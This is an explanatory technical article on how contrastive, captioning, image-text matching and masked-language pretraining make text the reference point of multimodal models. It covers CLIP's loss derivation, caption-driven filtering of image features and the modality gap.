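# How contrastive and captioning pretraining make text the semantic anchor of multimodal models

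## What does it mean for text to anchor a multimodal model?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that handles more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, audio, video or depth maps. Most of these models learn from examples that pair another modality with words, such as a photograph with its caption or a sound clip with a description. Researchers often call text the "anchor" of a model that learns this way, but they use the word for at least three roles, and text can play one of them without the others.

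### Encoders, embeddings and a shared space

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a vector, or list of numbers, called the input's embedding. An image encoder takes in pixels, and a text encoder takes in words. Training adjusts each network until similar inputs get similar vectors.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions.

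If an image encoder and a text encoder train separately, comparing their vectors is meaningless, because nothing ties the numbers in one to the numbers in the other. Joint training can give them a shared space, in which a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" have nearby vectors. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained its two encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

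The texts in those pairs are not careful descriptions. To train ALIGN, a similar Google model, Jia, Yang and colleagues gathered 1.8 billion images with their alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image (*Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, 2021). A random sample includes "motorcycle front wheel", "file london barge race 2 jpg" and "thumbnail for version as of 21". Even the best of these, "motorcycle front wheel", leaves out the motorcycle's colour and the background. The ALIGN team also discarded any text longer than 20 words.

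### Zero-shot classification, step by step

With a shared space, a model can sort images into classes such as dog, cat and car without any labelled examples of those classes.

1. Write a sentence for each class: "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a car".
2. Run each sentence through the text encoder to get three text embeddings.
3. Run the photograph through the image encoder to get one image embedding.
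4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, and pick the sentence with the highest score.

To turn the scores into probabilities, CLIP multiplies them by a learned factor, exponentiates them and rescales them to add up to one. Small differences between scores can therefore become large differences between probabilities. If the three cosines were 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20, and the factor were 100 (the maximum Radford and colleagues allowed), the probabilities would be about 95%, 5% and 0.1%.

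The text encoder in effect builds the classifier from sentences, so anyone who wants different classes can change the sentences without retraining. The wording of those sentences affects accuracy. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and a bare class name does not separate them. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by putting each name into the template "A photo of a {label}.", and by another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates.

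Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Their model did poorly at counting objects, classifying satellite images and judging the distance to the nearest car. "Zero-shot" means only that the model had no labelled examples from the task itself; the training captions may well have named the same classes thousands of times.

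### Four objectives and a short history

Most models in this field use one or more of four training objectives. A contrastive loss trains a model to give matching image-text pairs a higher similarity than the mismatched pairs in the same batch. Image-text matching trains a joint network to classify whether an image and a text belong together. Masked language modelling hides some words of a caption and trains the network to predict them from the remaining words and the image. A captioning loss trains a network to generate the whole caption from the image.

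Radford and colleagues trace the idea of training image models on accompanying text to 1999, when Mori and colleagues trained a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents paired with images. In 2016 Joulin and colleagues trained networks to predict words in the titles, descriptions and hashtags of Flickr photographs, and the resulting image features were about as useful as those learned from ImageNet labels. A year later Li and colleagues predicted short phrases instead of single words and reached 11.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. By 2020 three small projects had applied newer methods, with VirTex using captioning, ICMLM using masked language modelling and ConVIRT using a contrastive loss.

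Other researchers, working in parallel, merged the two modalities inside one network. *A Survey of Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists more than a dozen of these "fusion encoders", starting with ViLBERT and LXMERT in 2019. Most are trained with both masked language modelling and image-text matching. Fusion encoders suit questions that require the image and the text together. They are slow at search because the network has to process every image-text pair, whereas a model with two separate encoders can compute its embeddings once and store them.

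CLIP and ALIGN scaled up the two-encoder design considerably in 2021. CLIP's developers first tried captioning, but their captioning model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted a caption's words without their order. Switching that simpler model to a contrastive loss made it another four times more efficient. ALIGN scored 76.4% on ImageNet, almost the same as CLIP, with much less carefully filtered data. Contrastive training then became the default, and captioning seemed weaker until *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using equivalent data, computing power and model size. Captioning produced image encoders that were competitive on classification and better on tasks that combine vision and language.

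Multimodal language models, which receive images or other inputs and generate text, came next. Many reuse an image encoder from contrastive training. The LLaVA models use CLIP's, and Idefics3 uses one from SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss. More recent "native" models build several modalities into the core network from the start. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) divides them into models that take in many modalities but generate only text and models that also generate other modalities directly.

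Some designs drop the separate image encoder and lose some reading ability as a result. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compared a model built on a frozen encoder (one whose weights stay fixed during training) with encoder-free models of four sizes. On a digit-reading test, replacing a uniform image with the real one raised accuracy by 27.5 points with the frozen encoder and by 1.7 to 3.4 points without it. The paper attributes the difference to a reading ability that the encoder acquired in its own pretraining. An encoder's earlier training therefore still matters for systems built in 2026.

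### Text as a reference point

Text is an anchor in the most literal sense when its embeddings are fixed and training pulls the other encoders toward them. Many authors use the word more loosely, for any modality to which all the others are aligned. *Leveraging Auxiliary Information in Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) contrasts ImageBind, which connects its modalities through images, with LanguageBind, which connects them through language, and with GRAM, which has no central modality. *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) objects to anchoring on a single modality, arguing that the others are then represented in its terms.

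Whether text is the reference point depends on which encoders are updated during training and which pairs enter the loss. The clearest case would be a frozen text encoder that every other encoder is trained to match, while the clearest counterexample is a frozen image encoder paired with a trainable text encoder. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested several combinations of frozen and trainable encoders. Freezing the image encoder almost always gave the best result, and freezing the text encoder worked badly. On a dataset of 4 billion images, a frozen image encoder gave 70.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57.2% when the same pretrained encoder was trainable and 50.6% when both encoders started from scratch.

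CLIP trains both of its encoders from random weights, so in the strict sense it has no fixed reference point.

### Text as a filter

Text acts as a filter when captions determine which facts about an image remain in its embedding. To show this, researchers must vary what the captions mention, hold everything else constant, and check whether a small classifier, called a probe, can recover the omitted facts from the embedding.

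In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive models on captioned photographs of objects. The photographs varied independently in seven attributes, including colour, shape, size and camera height. They trained one model with captions that mentioned only colour, another with captions that mentioned colour and shape, and so on up to five attributes. Probes recovered the mentioned attributes accurately and the omitted ones poorly. In a simulation with independent attributes, probes explained almost all the variation in the mentioned attributes and almost none in the omitted ones. When the attributes were correlated, some omitted ones became partly predictable. Recovering an omitted attribute with a probe is therefore only weak evidence that captions don't filter what a model learns, unless one can rule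 out that the attribute was predictable from something the captions did mention.

Finding information in the embedding that captions almost never mention would count against the idea that text acts as a filter. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found several examples in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They randomly altered images, for instance with six levels of JPEG compression, and trained linear probes on the embeddings of 47 encoders. Probes on contrastive vision-language models could identify the compression level with over 80% accuracy, against about 17% by chance. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images alone, generally did worst. Yet Cai and colleagues found that concepts related to image post-processing appear, on average, in only 0.0118% of captions in LAION-400M, a public web dataset, or roughly one caption in 8,500.

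So web captions do not strictly filter what an encoder keeps. Ramos and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP's training altered images only by random cropping, which does not train an encoder to ignore compression. A large encoder may also have spare capacity to represent compression. In the simulation by Cai and colleagues, the embedding had exactly as many dimensions as the captions had reliable attributes, so there was no room for anything else. Compression may also help to match images with captions, since a caption that begins with "thumbnail" probably goes with a small, degraded image. Captions can clearly determine what an encoder keeps under controlled conditions, but how far they do so at web scale is much less settled.

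### Text as a channel

People query most multimodal models in words and get words back. Text is CLIP's channel in a modest sense, because its zero-shot answers are always a choice among sentences. A stronger claim is that multimodal models have trouble conveying information about things without names. Testing this requires showing that a model answers well about nameable things and badly about unnameable ones, even though its internal features contain enough information for both.

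*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern. Models had to match a marked shape in one image to one of four shapes in another. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open multimodal language model, scored 99.7% on familiar shapes such as stars and circles. It scored only 57.1% on random squiggles, even though a direct comparison of its internal features picked the right squiggle 86.1% of the time. Prompting the model to reason step by step in words lowered its squiggle score to 37.7%. Teaching models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

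The same study also has the best evidence that this dependence on words is not a hard limit. Models trained directly on the matching task did even better, while their internal features became harder to name. Visual information can evidently reach the answer without passing through a name, so the dependence seems to come from the usual training. A model that responds with an image or a robot movement would be a simpler counterexample, at least on the output side.

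Failures of the channel are easy to mistake for filtering, because both make the answer miss something in the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) distinguishes the two. It examined 83 cases in which a model's answer barely responded to changes in the image, and trained probes on the image encoders of six models to tell altered images from unaltered ones. The probes were right 72 to 79% of the time, while the answers seldom changed. Guessing gets some of these two-way decisions right, so the encoders carried the change imperfectly, but much of the loss came between the encoder and the answer.

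### One role without the others

DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without captions. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) froze it and trained a text encoder to match its features. Users can then classify and search images with words, even though captions had no part in forming those features. The team also added two small trainable blocks on top of the image encoder, and captions could influence which information those blocks pass on. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the same recipe, applied to DINOv2's successor, reaches 82.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. A high zero-shot score is therefore not evidence that captions shaped the encoder's image features.

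In the captioning models that Tschannen and colleagues trained, captions could act as a filter on what the image encoder learned. The models classify an image by scoring how probable each class name is as its caption. Images and text don't share an embedding space in these models, so there is no text embedding for an image to approach.

Text can also shape a model's features when the model no longer takes text as input. Many developers keep CLIP's image encoder, discard its text encoder and train an ordinary classifier on the image embeddings. The classifier still relies on features that the image encoder learned through training on captions.

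## How does contrastive training let captions decide what an image encoder keeps?

CLIP's loss treats images and texts the same, but it affects the two encoders differently because most captions mention only a small part of what a picture shows. The loss rewards the image encoder only for storing what helps match pictures with captions.

### The loss, term by term

Most researchers call CLIP's loss InfoNCE, the name that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) gave it in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs. The image encoder turns image i into a vector uᵢ and the text encoder turns caption j into a vector vⱼ, both of length one. The score of image i with caption j is their cosine similarity divided by a learned number τ, the temperature:

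sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / τ

The loss has two halves, and training minimises their average:

image to text: −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

text to image: −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ]

In the image-to-text half, the fraction is the probability the model gives the correct caption among the N captions in the batch. Raising the matching pair's score increases the numerator, and lowering the scores of the mismatched pairs, or "negatives", shrinks the rest of the denominator. The text-to-image half does the same with images as the candidates. The loss is log N when every candidate gets the same score, and it approaches zero as the probability of the correct candidate approaches one.

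CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so log N was about 10.4. Radford and colleagues compare each training step to a new classification task with 32,768 classes, one example per class and captions for class names. Developers still use this loss. *Clipstral* (2026) describes an encoder for images, video and text that Mistral trained with it on about 150,000 pairs per step.

CLIP divides its similarity scores by a temperature, both in training and in zero-shot classification. During training, the temperature fell from 0.07 to 0.01. A lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes one caption about twice as probable as another at the starting temperature and about 148 times as probable at the final one. At low temperatures, the highest-scoring wrong captions therefore contribute far more to the softmax denominator than the other wrong captions, so training concentrates on these near misses.

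Both halves of the loss compare images with captions. Neither compares two images or two captions, so separating the embeddings of two photographs lowers the loss only if it helps match them with their captions.

SigLIP's loss drops the competition between candidates. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every image-text combination in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question:

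−(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t uᵢ · vⱼ + b) )

Here σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) turns a score into a probability, and zᵢⱼ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other. The learned factor t serves the same purpose as 1/τ. The learned bias b starts at −10 because almost every combination is a mismatch. A score of −10 gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is close to the true share of matches in a batch of 32,768 pairs, 1 in 32,768. The sigmoid loss did clearly better than the usual loss in batches smaller than about 16,000, but the difference faded in larger ones. The sigmoid loss also needs less memory. The two losses reward nearly the same thing, as the next derivation shows.

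### What the best score measures

Suppose a model receives one image x and N captions. One caption comes from p(y|x), the distribution of captions people write for that image, and the others come from p(y), the distribution of captions in general. How likely is caption i to be the one written for x?

If caption i is the match, the probability of seeing this set of captions is p(yᵢ|x) times p(yₗ) for each of the others. Bayes' rule compares that product across all N possibilities. Dividing every product by the general probabilities of all N captions leaves a simple answer:

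P(caption i is the match) = r(x, yᵢ) / Σⱼ r(x, yⱼ), where r(x, y) = p(y|x) / p(y)

The loss is a cross-entropy, so it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these true ones. The model's probabilities have the same form, with exp(s) in place of r. The best score is therefore

s(x, y) = log [ p(y|x) / p(y) ] + constant

For example, if "a dog" makes up 1% of all captions but 50% of the captions people would write for a certain photograph, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is about 3.9. A phrase that is equally common for every image has a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0, however often it appears.

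The image-to-text half alone would allow a different constant for each image, because a factor shared by all the candidate captions cancels. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) point out this ambiguity for the one-directional loss in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. The text-to-image half allows a different constant for each caption, so only a single overall constant satisfies both halves. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) prove this and show that the sigmoid loss has the same optimum. With the sigmoid loss, the constant is −log(N − 1), or about −10.4 for N = 32,768 pairs, which is close to the starting bias of −10.

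The image affects this formula only through p(y|x). If people are as likely to write any given caption for one photograph as for another, the two photographs have identical ideal scores, and an encoder can give them the same vector without raising the loss. The image embedding therefore needs to keep only the information that helps predict the caption.

Real models only approximate this optimum. Gupta and colleagues note that cosine similarity is bounded, while the ideal score is not. An embedding with a few hundred dimensions also cannot reproduce every possible pattern of scores.

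### How much of an image the loss can reward

The average of log r over real image-caption pairs is the mutual information between images and captions, I(X;Y). It measures how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the caption, and van den Oord and colleagues showed that the loss puts a lower limit on it:

I(X;Y) ≥ log N − loss

Rearranging the inequality shows that the loss cannot fall below log N − I(X;Y). This limit does not depend on the encoders, so a larger network cannot reduce the loss below it. The inequality also holds when embeddings replace the raw images and texts. Adding a fact to the image embedding can lower the resulting limit only if the fact is relevant to the caption.

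The loss also can't fall below zero, so the shared information that can be measured from a batch of N pairs is at most log₂ N bits, or 15 bits for CLIP's batches. Van den Oord and colleagues designed the method with the difference between images and labels in mind. They wrote that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label chosen from 1,024 categories contains 10.

Some researchers have used log N − loss to estimate mutual information, but Ryu and colleagues show that it isn't a valid estimate. When the true value is 2 bits, log N − loss can reach at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64. They built a corrected version of the loss that estimates mutual information well, but it did not produce better image features. They conclude that contrastive training works because the model learns the ratio r in a structured form, not because it maximises or measures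 information accurately. This is consistent with the argument here, which depends on the ratio and uses the inequality only as a limit.

### Four images and two sets of captions

An example batch contains four photographs: a dog with a red collar, a dog with a blue collar, a cat with a red collar and a cat with a blue collar.

Suppose the captions name only the animal, so two read "a dog" and two read "a cat". The text encoder gives identical captions identical vectors, so a dog photograph scores the same with both dog captions. The correct caption can get a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The minimum is also log 2 when matching captions to photographs. If one dog photograph scores higher with "a dog" than the other does, the loss on its own caption goes down, but the loss on the other photograph's caption goes up by more. The general limit gives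 the same figure, since log N is log 4 and the mutual information between the captions and images is log 2.

When captions say only "a dog" or "a cat", an image encoder needs just one dimension to minimize the contrastive loss. Suppose a batch has two dogs and two cats, with the dog images and captions at 1 and the cat images and captions at −1. If the encoder also stores collar colour in a second dimension that the captions don't use, the dog images move to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), while "a dog" stays at (1, 0). At a temperature of 1, the loss rises from 0.82 to 0.91, because image embeddings have length one, and those that point partly toward a collar colour point less toward their captions. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, both losses equal log 2 to dozens of decimal places, so storing the collar colour has almost no effect on the loss.

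So storing the collar never helps, but at a low temperature it does almost no harm. Contrastive training therefore doesn't have to erase details that captions leave out, such as the traces of JPEG compression that Ramos and colleagues found.

| | Captions name the animal only | Captions name the animal and the collar |
|---|---|---|
| Best loss if the image embedding holds the animal only | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
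| Best loss if it holds the animal and the collar | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | approaches 0 |

If the captions mention the collar, as in "a dog with a red collar", the embeddings of each image and its caption can share a corner of a square. Each matching pair then has a cosine of 1 and no other pair has a cosine above 0, so the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is almost zero. An image encoder that ignored the collar would still have a loss of log 2. Only the captions differ between the two cases, which use the same photographs, loss function and architecture.

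### Why a symmetric loss has lopsided effects

Real captions don't consistently mention the same details. Suppose half the captions for red-collared dogs say "a dog" and the other half say "a dog with a red collar". The text encoder can represent everything in the caption it receives, but the image encoder receives only the photograph and has to produce a single vector that scores well with either caption. If that vector points strongly toward "red collar", it matches the captions that mention the collar better and the others worse.

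The best compromise for the image encoder is to weight each fact about an image by how likely a caption is to mention it. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) calls the underlying condition information imbalance, meaning that one modality holds more information than the other. An accurate caption mostly describes things that are in the image, so nearly every word helps to pick out the right image and the text encoder can leave out little, whereas much of what is in the image doesn't help to pick out the right caption.

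The asymmetry is a matter of degree, because web texts also contain words that can't be predicted from the image. One text in ALIGN's training data is "file london barge race 2 jpg", and a photograph of boats gives no clue to the "2 jpg". The text encoder can ignore such fragments for the same reason that the image encoder can ignore collars.

Captions are likely to omit small objects, and today's encoders are bad at recognizing them. *Clipstral* introduces a test in which a model has to classify small details in high-resolution photographs. Given the full images, every encoder tested scored within 10 percentage points of chance. Sparse captions may well contribute to this, but the result doesn't isolate their effect. Compressing an image of several megapixels into one vector (1,024 numbers in Clipstral's case) could lose the same details whatever the captions said.

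### Which facts do captions favour?

Researchers had noticed that CLIP-like models are worse at recognising attributes, such as colours and materials, than objects. Schrodi and colleagues asked whether the models are biased toward objects and, if so, why. They started with 98 published contrastive models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, trained on datasets ranging from about a million to billions of image-text pairs.

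Attributes might be harder to recognise than objects, so poor accuracy on them doesn't prove a bias towards objects. The team therefore measured the embeddings directly. They computed how much more similar two images are when they share an object than when they don't, did the same for attributes, and took half the difference. A positive result means that objects influence the embedding more than attributes do. Most of the 98 models had positive values, and models trained on larger datasets had smaller ones. But the bias had no clear relation to accuracy on attributes, and models that were better at objects were usually better at attributes too.

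In LAION-2B, a public dataset of about two billion web images and captions, attribute words appear more often than object words, so word frequency doesn't explain the bias toward objects. Schrodi and colleagues propose that the bias depends instead on the probability of a word given the image. A caption for a photograph of a dog will very probably contain "dog" but will probably omit any given attribute of the dog. They call this a caption presence bias. The derivation above leads to the same expectation, because r has a word's overall frequency in its denominator, so the score depends on how far the image raises the word's probability above that frequency.

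To test this idea, researchers used images whose contents they fully controlled. They took handwritten digits and varied their stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A complete caption named the digit and all five attributes in random order, such as "swelling-thickening-6-red-small-fracture". They then trained small CLIP models from scratch. In one experiment, they trained five models, each with captions that always mentioned one factor, different for each model, and one other factor chosen at random. Each model became biased toward the factor its captions always mentioned, whether that was the digit, the colour or the thickness. The bias was larger in the image encoder than in the text encoder, as expected from the argument about imbalance.

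In another experiment, the team separated the two probabilities by arranging the captions so that every word, whether digit or attribute, appeared equally often in the dataset, but only the digit appeared in every caption. The image encoders were still biased toward digits, with values between 0.34 and 0.41 depending on embedding size. When every caption mentioned all the factors, the bias fell to between 0.14 and 0.22.

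It did not fall to zero, so caption presence can't be the whole cause. Another likely cause is that there are ten digits but only two sizes, so naming the digit rules out about nine tenths of the other captions in a batch, while naming the size rules out half.

The central experiment varied how many attributes the captions mentioned, from one to all five, while keeping the images the same. As the captions mentioned more attributes, the bias toward digits shrank and accuracy rose. Cai and colleagues' probe results are consistent with this.

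Schrodi and colleagues also trained three CLIP models on real web data, using about nine million image-caption pairs from the CC12M dataset. One model got full captions, one got captions with the first or second half removed, and one got a random quarter of each caption. The model trained on full captions was clearly better at retrieval than the one trained on half captions. It also had a smaller separation between image and text embeddings, which was the main thing the team was testing. The team doesn't report the object bias of these three models, so the causal evidence on what the image encoder keeps comes from the digit data.

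### Why image and text embeddings stay apart

CLIP's training rewards high similarity between matching images and texts, yet the two sets of embeddings end up in different regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, in a space where no two points are more than 2 apart.

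They attribute this to how neural networks are initialized. The embeddings from any one encoder tend to lie in a narrow cone of directions. In the trained encoders they examined, the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen embeddings was between 0.47 and 0.56, compared with about 0 for evenly spread directions. In an image network with random weights, the average was 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, so a model with two encoders starts with its images in one cone and its texts in another.

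Training then fails to bring the cones together. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other, the loss rose. This increase gradually disappeared as they raised the temperature. In a small simulation, it also disappeared when they removed the mismatched pairs, in which an image lies closer to another image's caption than to its own.

Another of their experiments is evidence against the cones being the main cause. They rotated the text embeddings before training so that the gap was almost zero, at 0.04. After training, the gap was 0.75, compared with 1.30 in a model that started normally. The starting position clearly matters, but a model that started with almost no gap still developed one more than half as large as the normal model's.

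Schrodi and colleagues argue that information imbalance is the main cause. An image encoder can't predict what an image's caption will contain, which limits how similar a matching pair can become. Once the model reaches that limit, it can reduce the loss further only by making mismatched pairs less similar. Every mismatched pair consists of an image and a text, so this pushes the images as a group away from the texts as a group.

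Their digit experiments support this. When captions were complete, training closed a gap that was large at the start, which the cone account does not predict. When captions left out attributes, a gap remained. The CC12M models followed the same pattern.

They also suggest that the gap helps the model express uncertainty. To test this, they took the CC12M model trained on full captions and continued training it on quarter captions, which make the correct match harder to determine. A model can become less confident by raising the temperature or by moving its embeddings. The gap grew much more when they froze the temperature than when they let it change.

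Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) instead attribute the gap to the loss itself. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, they removed the differences between modalities and the initial separation, found that a gap still formed, and proposed calling it a "contrastive gap". Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with two copies of one image encoder that received the same images, and the final gap was only 0.06. It was 0.27 when they randomly cropped one encoder's image half the time, so that it held less information than the other encoder's image.

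In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) also trained two image encoders with identical starting weights, this time on handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the gap between the two encoders' embeddings was 0.75, and a simple classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder an embedding came from. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the gap was about 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance. Mager and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss actively creates the gap at low temperatures, whatever the data.

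The experiment doesn't quite rule out a role for the data. Each encoder received its own randomly rotated, cropped and noisy version of the digit, so neither input could be fully predicted from the other. They likewise assume in their mathematical argument that the model will always rank some pairs wrongly. If so, shrinking all the differences between scores reduces the penalty for these mistakes, which pulls the captions into a tight cluster at a distance from the image.

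In both accounts, a gap forms when the model can't match every pair perfectly, the temperature is low, and all the negatives come from the other modality. Mager's two encoders got equal amounts of information on average, which suggests that "imbalance" is too narrow a word. It is enough for each side to have information the other lacks. This very often happens because captions omit most of the image, but the temperature and the choice of negatives are part of the loss. Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several others, including mismatched pairs and too little training.

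### Are images mapped onto text?

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of their shared embedding space, a separation called the modality gap. A photograph of a dog therefore does not end up at the position of the caption "a dog". Schrodi and colleagues found that a classifier can separate all the images from all the texts using only two well-chosen dimensions.

Zero-shot classification works despite the gap between image and text embeddings because it depends only on which caption scores highest. Adding the same vector to every image embedding changes each caption's score by the dot product of that vector and the caption's embedding. If this dot product is about the same for every caption, all the scores change by about the same amount and the same caption still scores highest. The gap is roughly a shift of this kind. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) finds that the gap's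 main component lies roughly along a single direction, and that its effect on a task depends on how the task uses the embeddings.

This helps explain why attempts to remove the gap have had mixed results. Across the 98 models, a larger gap was associated with slightly better performance, probably because larger models and training datasets tend to produce both. Deleting the dimensions that separate images from texts closed the gap but made performance worse. Mager and colleagues had more success fine-tuning CLIP with about 1% of negatives drawn from the same modality. The gap fell from 0.88 to 0.12, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 51.9% to 54.0%. With 50% of negatives from the same modality, the gap fell to 0.05, but accuracy dropped to 46.3%. Raising the temperature instead removed nearly all of the gap but reduced accuracy to 15.5%. The size of the gap is therefore a poor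 guide to how well a model connects images with words.

Images and texts also seem to be arranged differently in the embedding space. This is a more serious objection to the idea that images move to their captions than a uniform shift, which would be easy to correct. For each class in several image datasets, Schrodi and colleagues averaged the image embeddings and, separately, the text embeddings. They then ranked the other classes from nearest to farthest in each modality and compared the two rankings. On their scale, identical rankings score 0 and unrelated ones average 0.5. CLIP scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On the datasets with 100 classes, both CLIP and SigLIP scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the rankings agreed no better than chance.

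That is surprisingly low, but it doesn't show that the two arrangements have nothing in common. The measure weights every pair of classes equally, and with 100 classes, most are far from any given one. It isn't obvious in either modality whether a spaniel is nearer to a teapot or a lorry. In the same paper, the direction for an attribute or object computed from texts had a cosine of 0.38 to 0.46 with the direction computed from images, which is far above chance for vectors with this many dimensions.

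The contrastive loss never compares two images or two texts directly, so some disagreement between models can be expected. It does determine the pattern of similarities between images and texts. Gupta and colleagues compared models that different teams had trained on different data, and found that the positions of the embeddings had little in common but the angles between images and texts were largely the same. A single rotation and a shift of the average lined up one model's image embeddings with another's. Gupta and colleagues had calculated the rotation from images alone, but it also lined up the models' text embeddings.

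Image embeddings also contain information that text embeddings don't. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), information shared by images and texts lies in one set of directions, image-specific information in another, and text-specific information in a third. Similarly, when no caption mentioned the collar in the four-image example, the encoder could store it in a dimension that the captions didn't use, where it had almost no effect on the match.

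## What do image-text matching and masked language modelling add?

Unlike CLIP's loss, image-text matching (ITM) and masked language modelling (MLM) usually train a fusion encoder, which processes parts of the image and the words of the caption together. This lets the network relate individual words to individual parts of the image, but both losses still reward only image information relevant to captions.

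### How a joint network combines an image and a caption

The network represents an image as a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of the image, and the caption as a sequence of word vectors. In early models, the pieces were usually regions picked out by a pretrained object detector. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) used 36 regions per image. Later models mostly cut the image into square patches.

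Attention layers then mix the vectors. For each vector, a layer scores its match with every vector in a chosen set, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the set. If the set comes from the image, the vector for the word "collar" can draw mostly on the region that shows the collar. Du and colleagues distinguish single-stream networks, which put words and image pieces into one sequence, from dual-stream networks, which keep two sequences and link them with attention.

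A good part of the benefit comes from attention between the modalities rather than from any loss. In *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*, Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021) trained two models with the same losses and number of parameters, then tested how often each ranked the photograph that matched a caption first among 1,000. The model with attention between the modalities did so 41.9% of the time, and the model without it did so 16.9% of the time.

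### Image-text matching and hard negatives

In ITM the joint network receives an image and a text and outputs a probability p that they belong together. The loss is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a real pair and 0 for a mismatch.

Suppose half the pairs are real and the other half combine an image x with a random caption y. A given combination turns up as a real pair in proportion to p(y|x) and as a mismatch in proportion to p(y). The best possible output is therefore

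P(match) = p(y|x) / [ p(y|x) + p(y) ] = r / (1 + r)

where r is the same ratio that the contrastive loss estimates. In the earlier example, where r was 50 for the caption "a dog", the ideal output is 50/51, or 98%. An image detail that never affects the caption cannot change r, so ITM gives the network no more reason to keep it than CLIP's loss does.

CLIP and a joint network differ in how closely they can approximate the ratio. CLIP has to express it as a product of two vectors, while a joint network can compute almost any function of the pair. Hendricks and colleagues replaced the ITM classification loss with a contrastive one and found that the choice of loss mattered much less than the network's architecture. With a single joint layer, the contrastive version was slightly worse on the Flickr30k photographs (35.7% against 37.3%) and no different on a second dataset. Without attention between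 the modalities, the contrastive loss raised the score from 15.0% to 19.7%.

Random mismatches are usually easy to spot, since most captions have nothing to do with a given photograph. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced a way to pick harder ones. Its model, ALBEF, has separate image and text encoders trained with a contrastive loss, and a joint network that combines their outputs. For each image, the training procedure draws one wrong caption from the batch, favouring captions with higher contrastive similarity to the image. It also draws one wrong image for each caption. The contrastive loss already uses these similarities, so they don't have to be computed again for the selection.

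Hard negatives change the classifier's ideal output, because the wrong captions now come from a distribution proportional to p(y) · exp(s), where s is the contrastive score. If the contrastive scores were perfect, exp(s) would be proportional to r, and the product would be proportional to p(y|x). Wrong captions would then have the same distribution as right ones, and the classifier could do no better than give every pair the same probability. ITM with hard negatives therefore trains the joint network on what the two separate encoders still get wrong.

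Sparse captions can lead image-text matching to treat a correct caption as a mismatch. If photographs of two dogs differ only in the dogs' collars and both captions read "a dog", the hardest negative caption for one photograph is identical to its own, but the loss still counts it as a mismatch. Li and colleagues noticed that a caption from another pair can also fit an image, and they softened the targets of their contrastive loss with predictions from a slowly updated copy of the model, but kept their image-text matching labels strictly yes or no.

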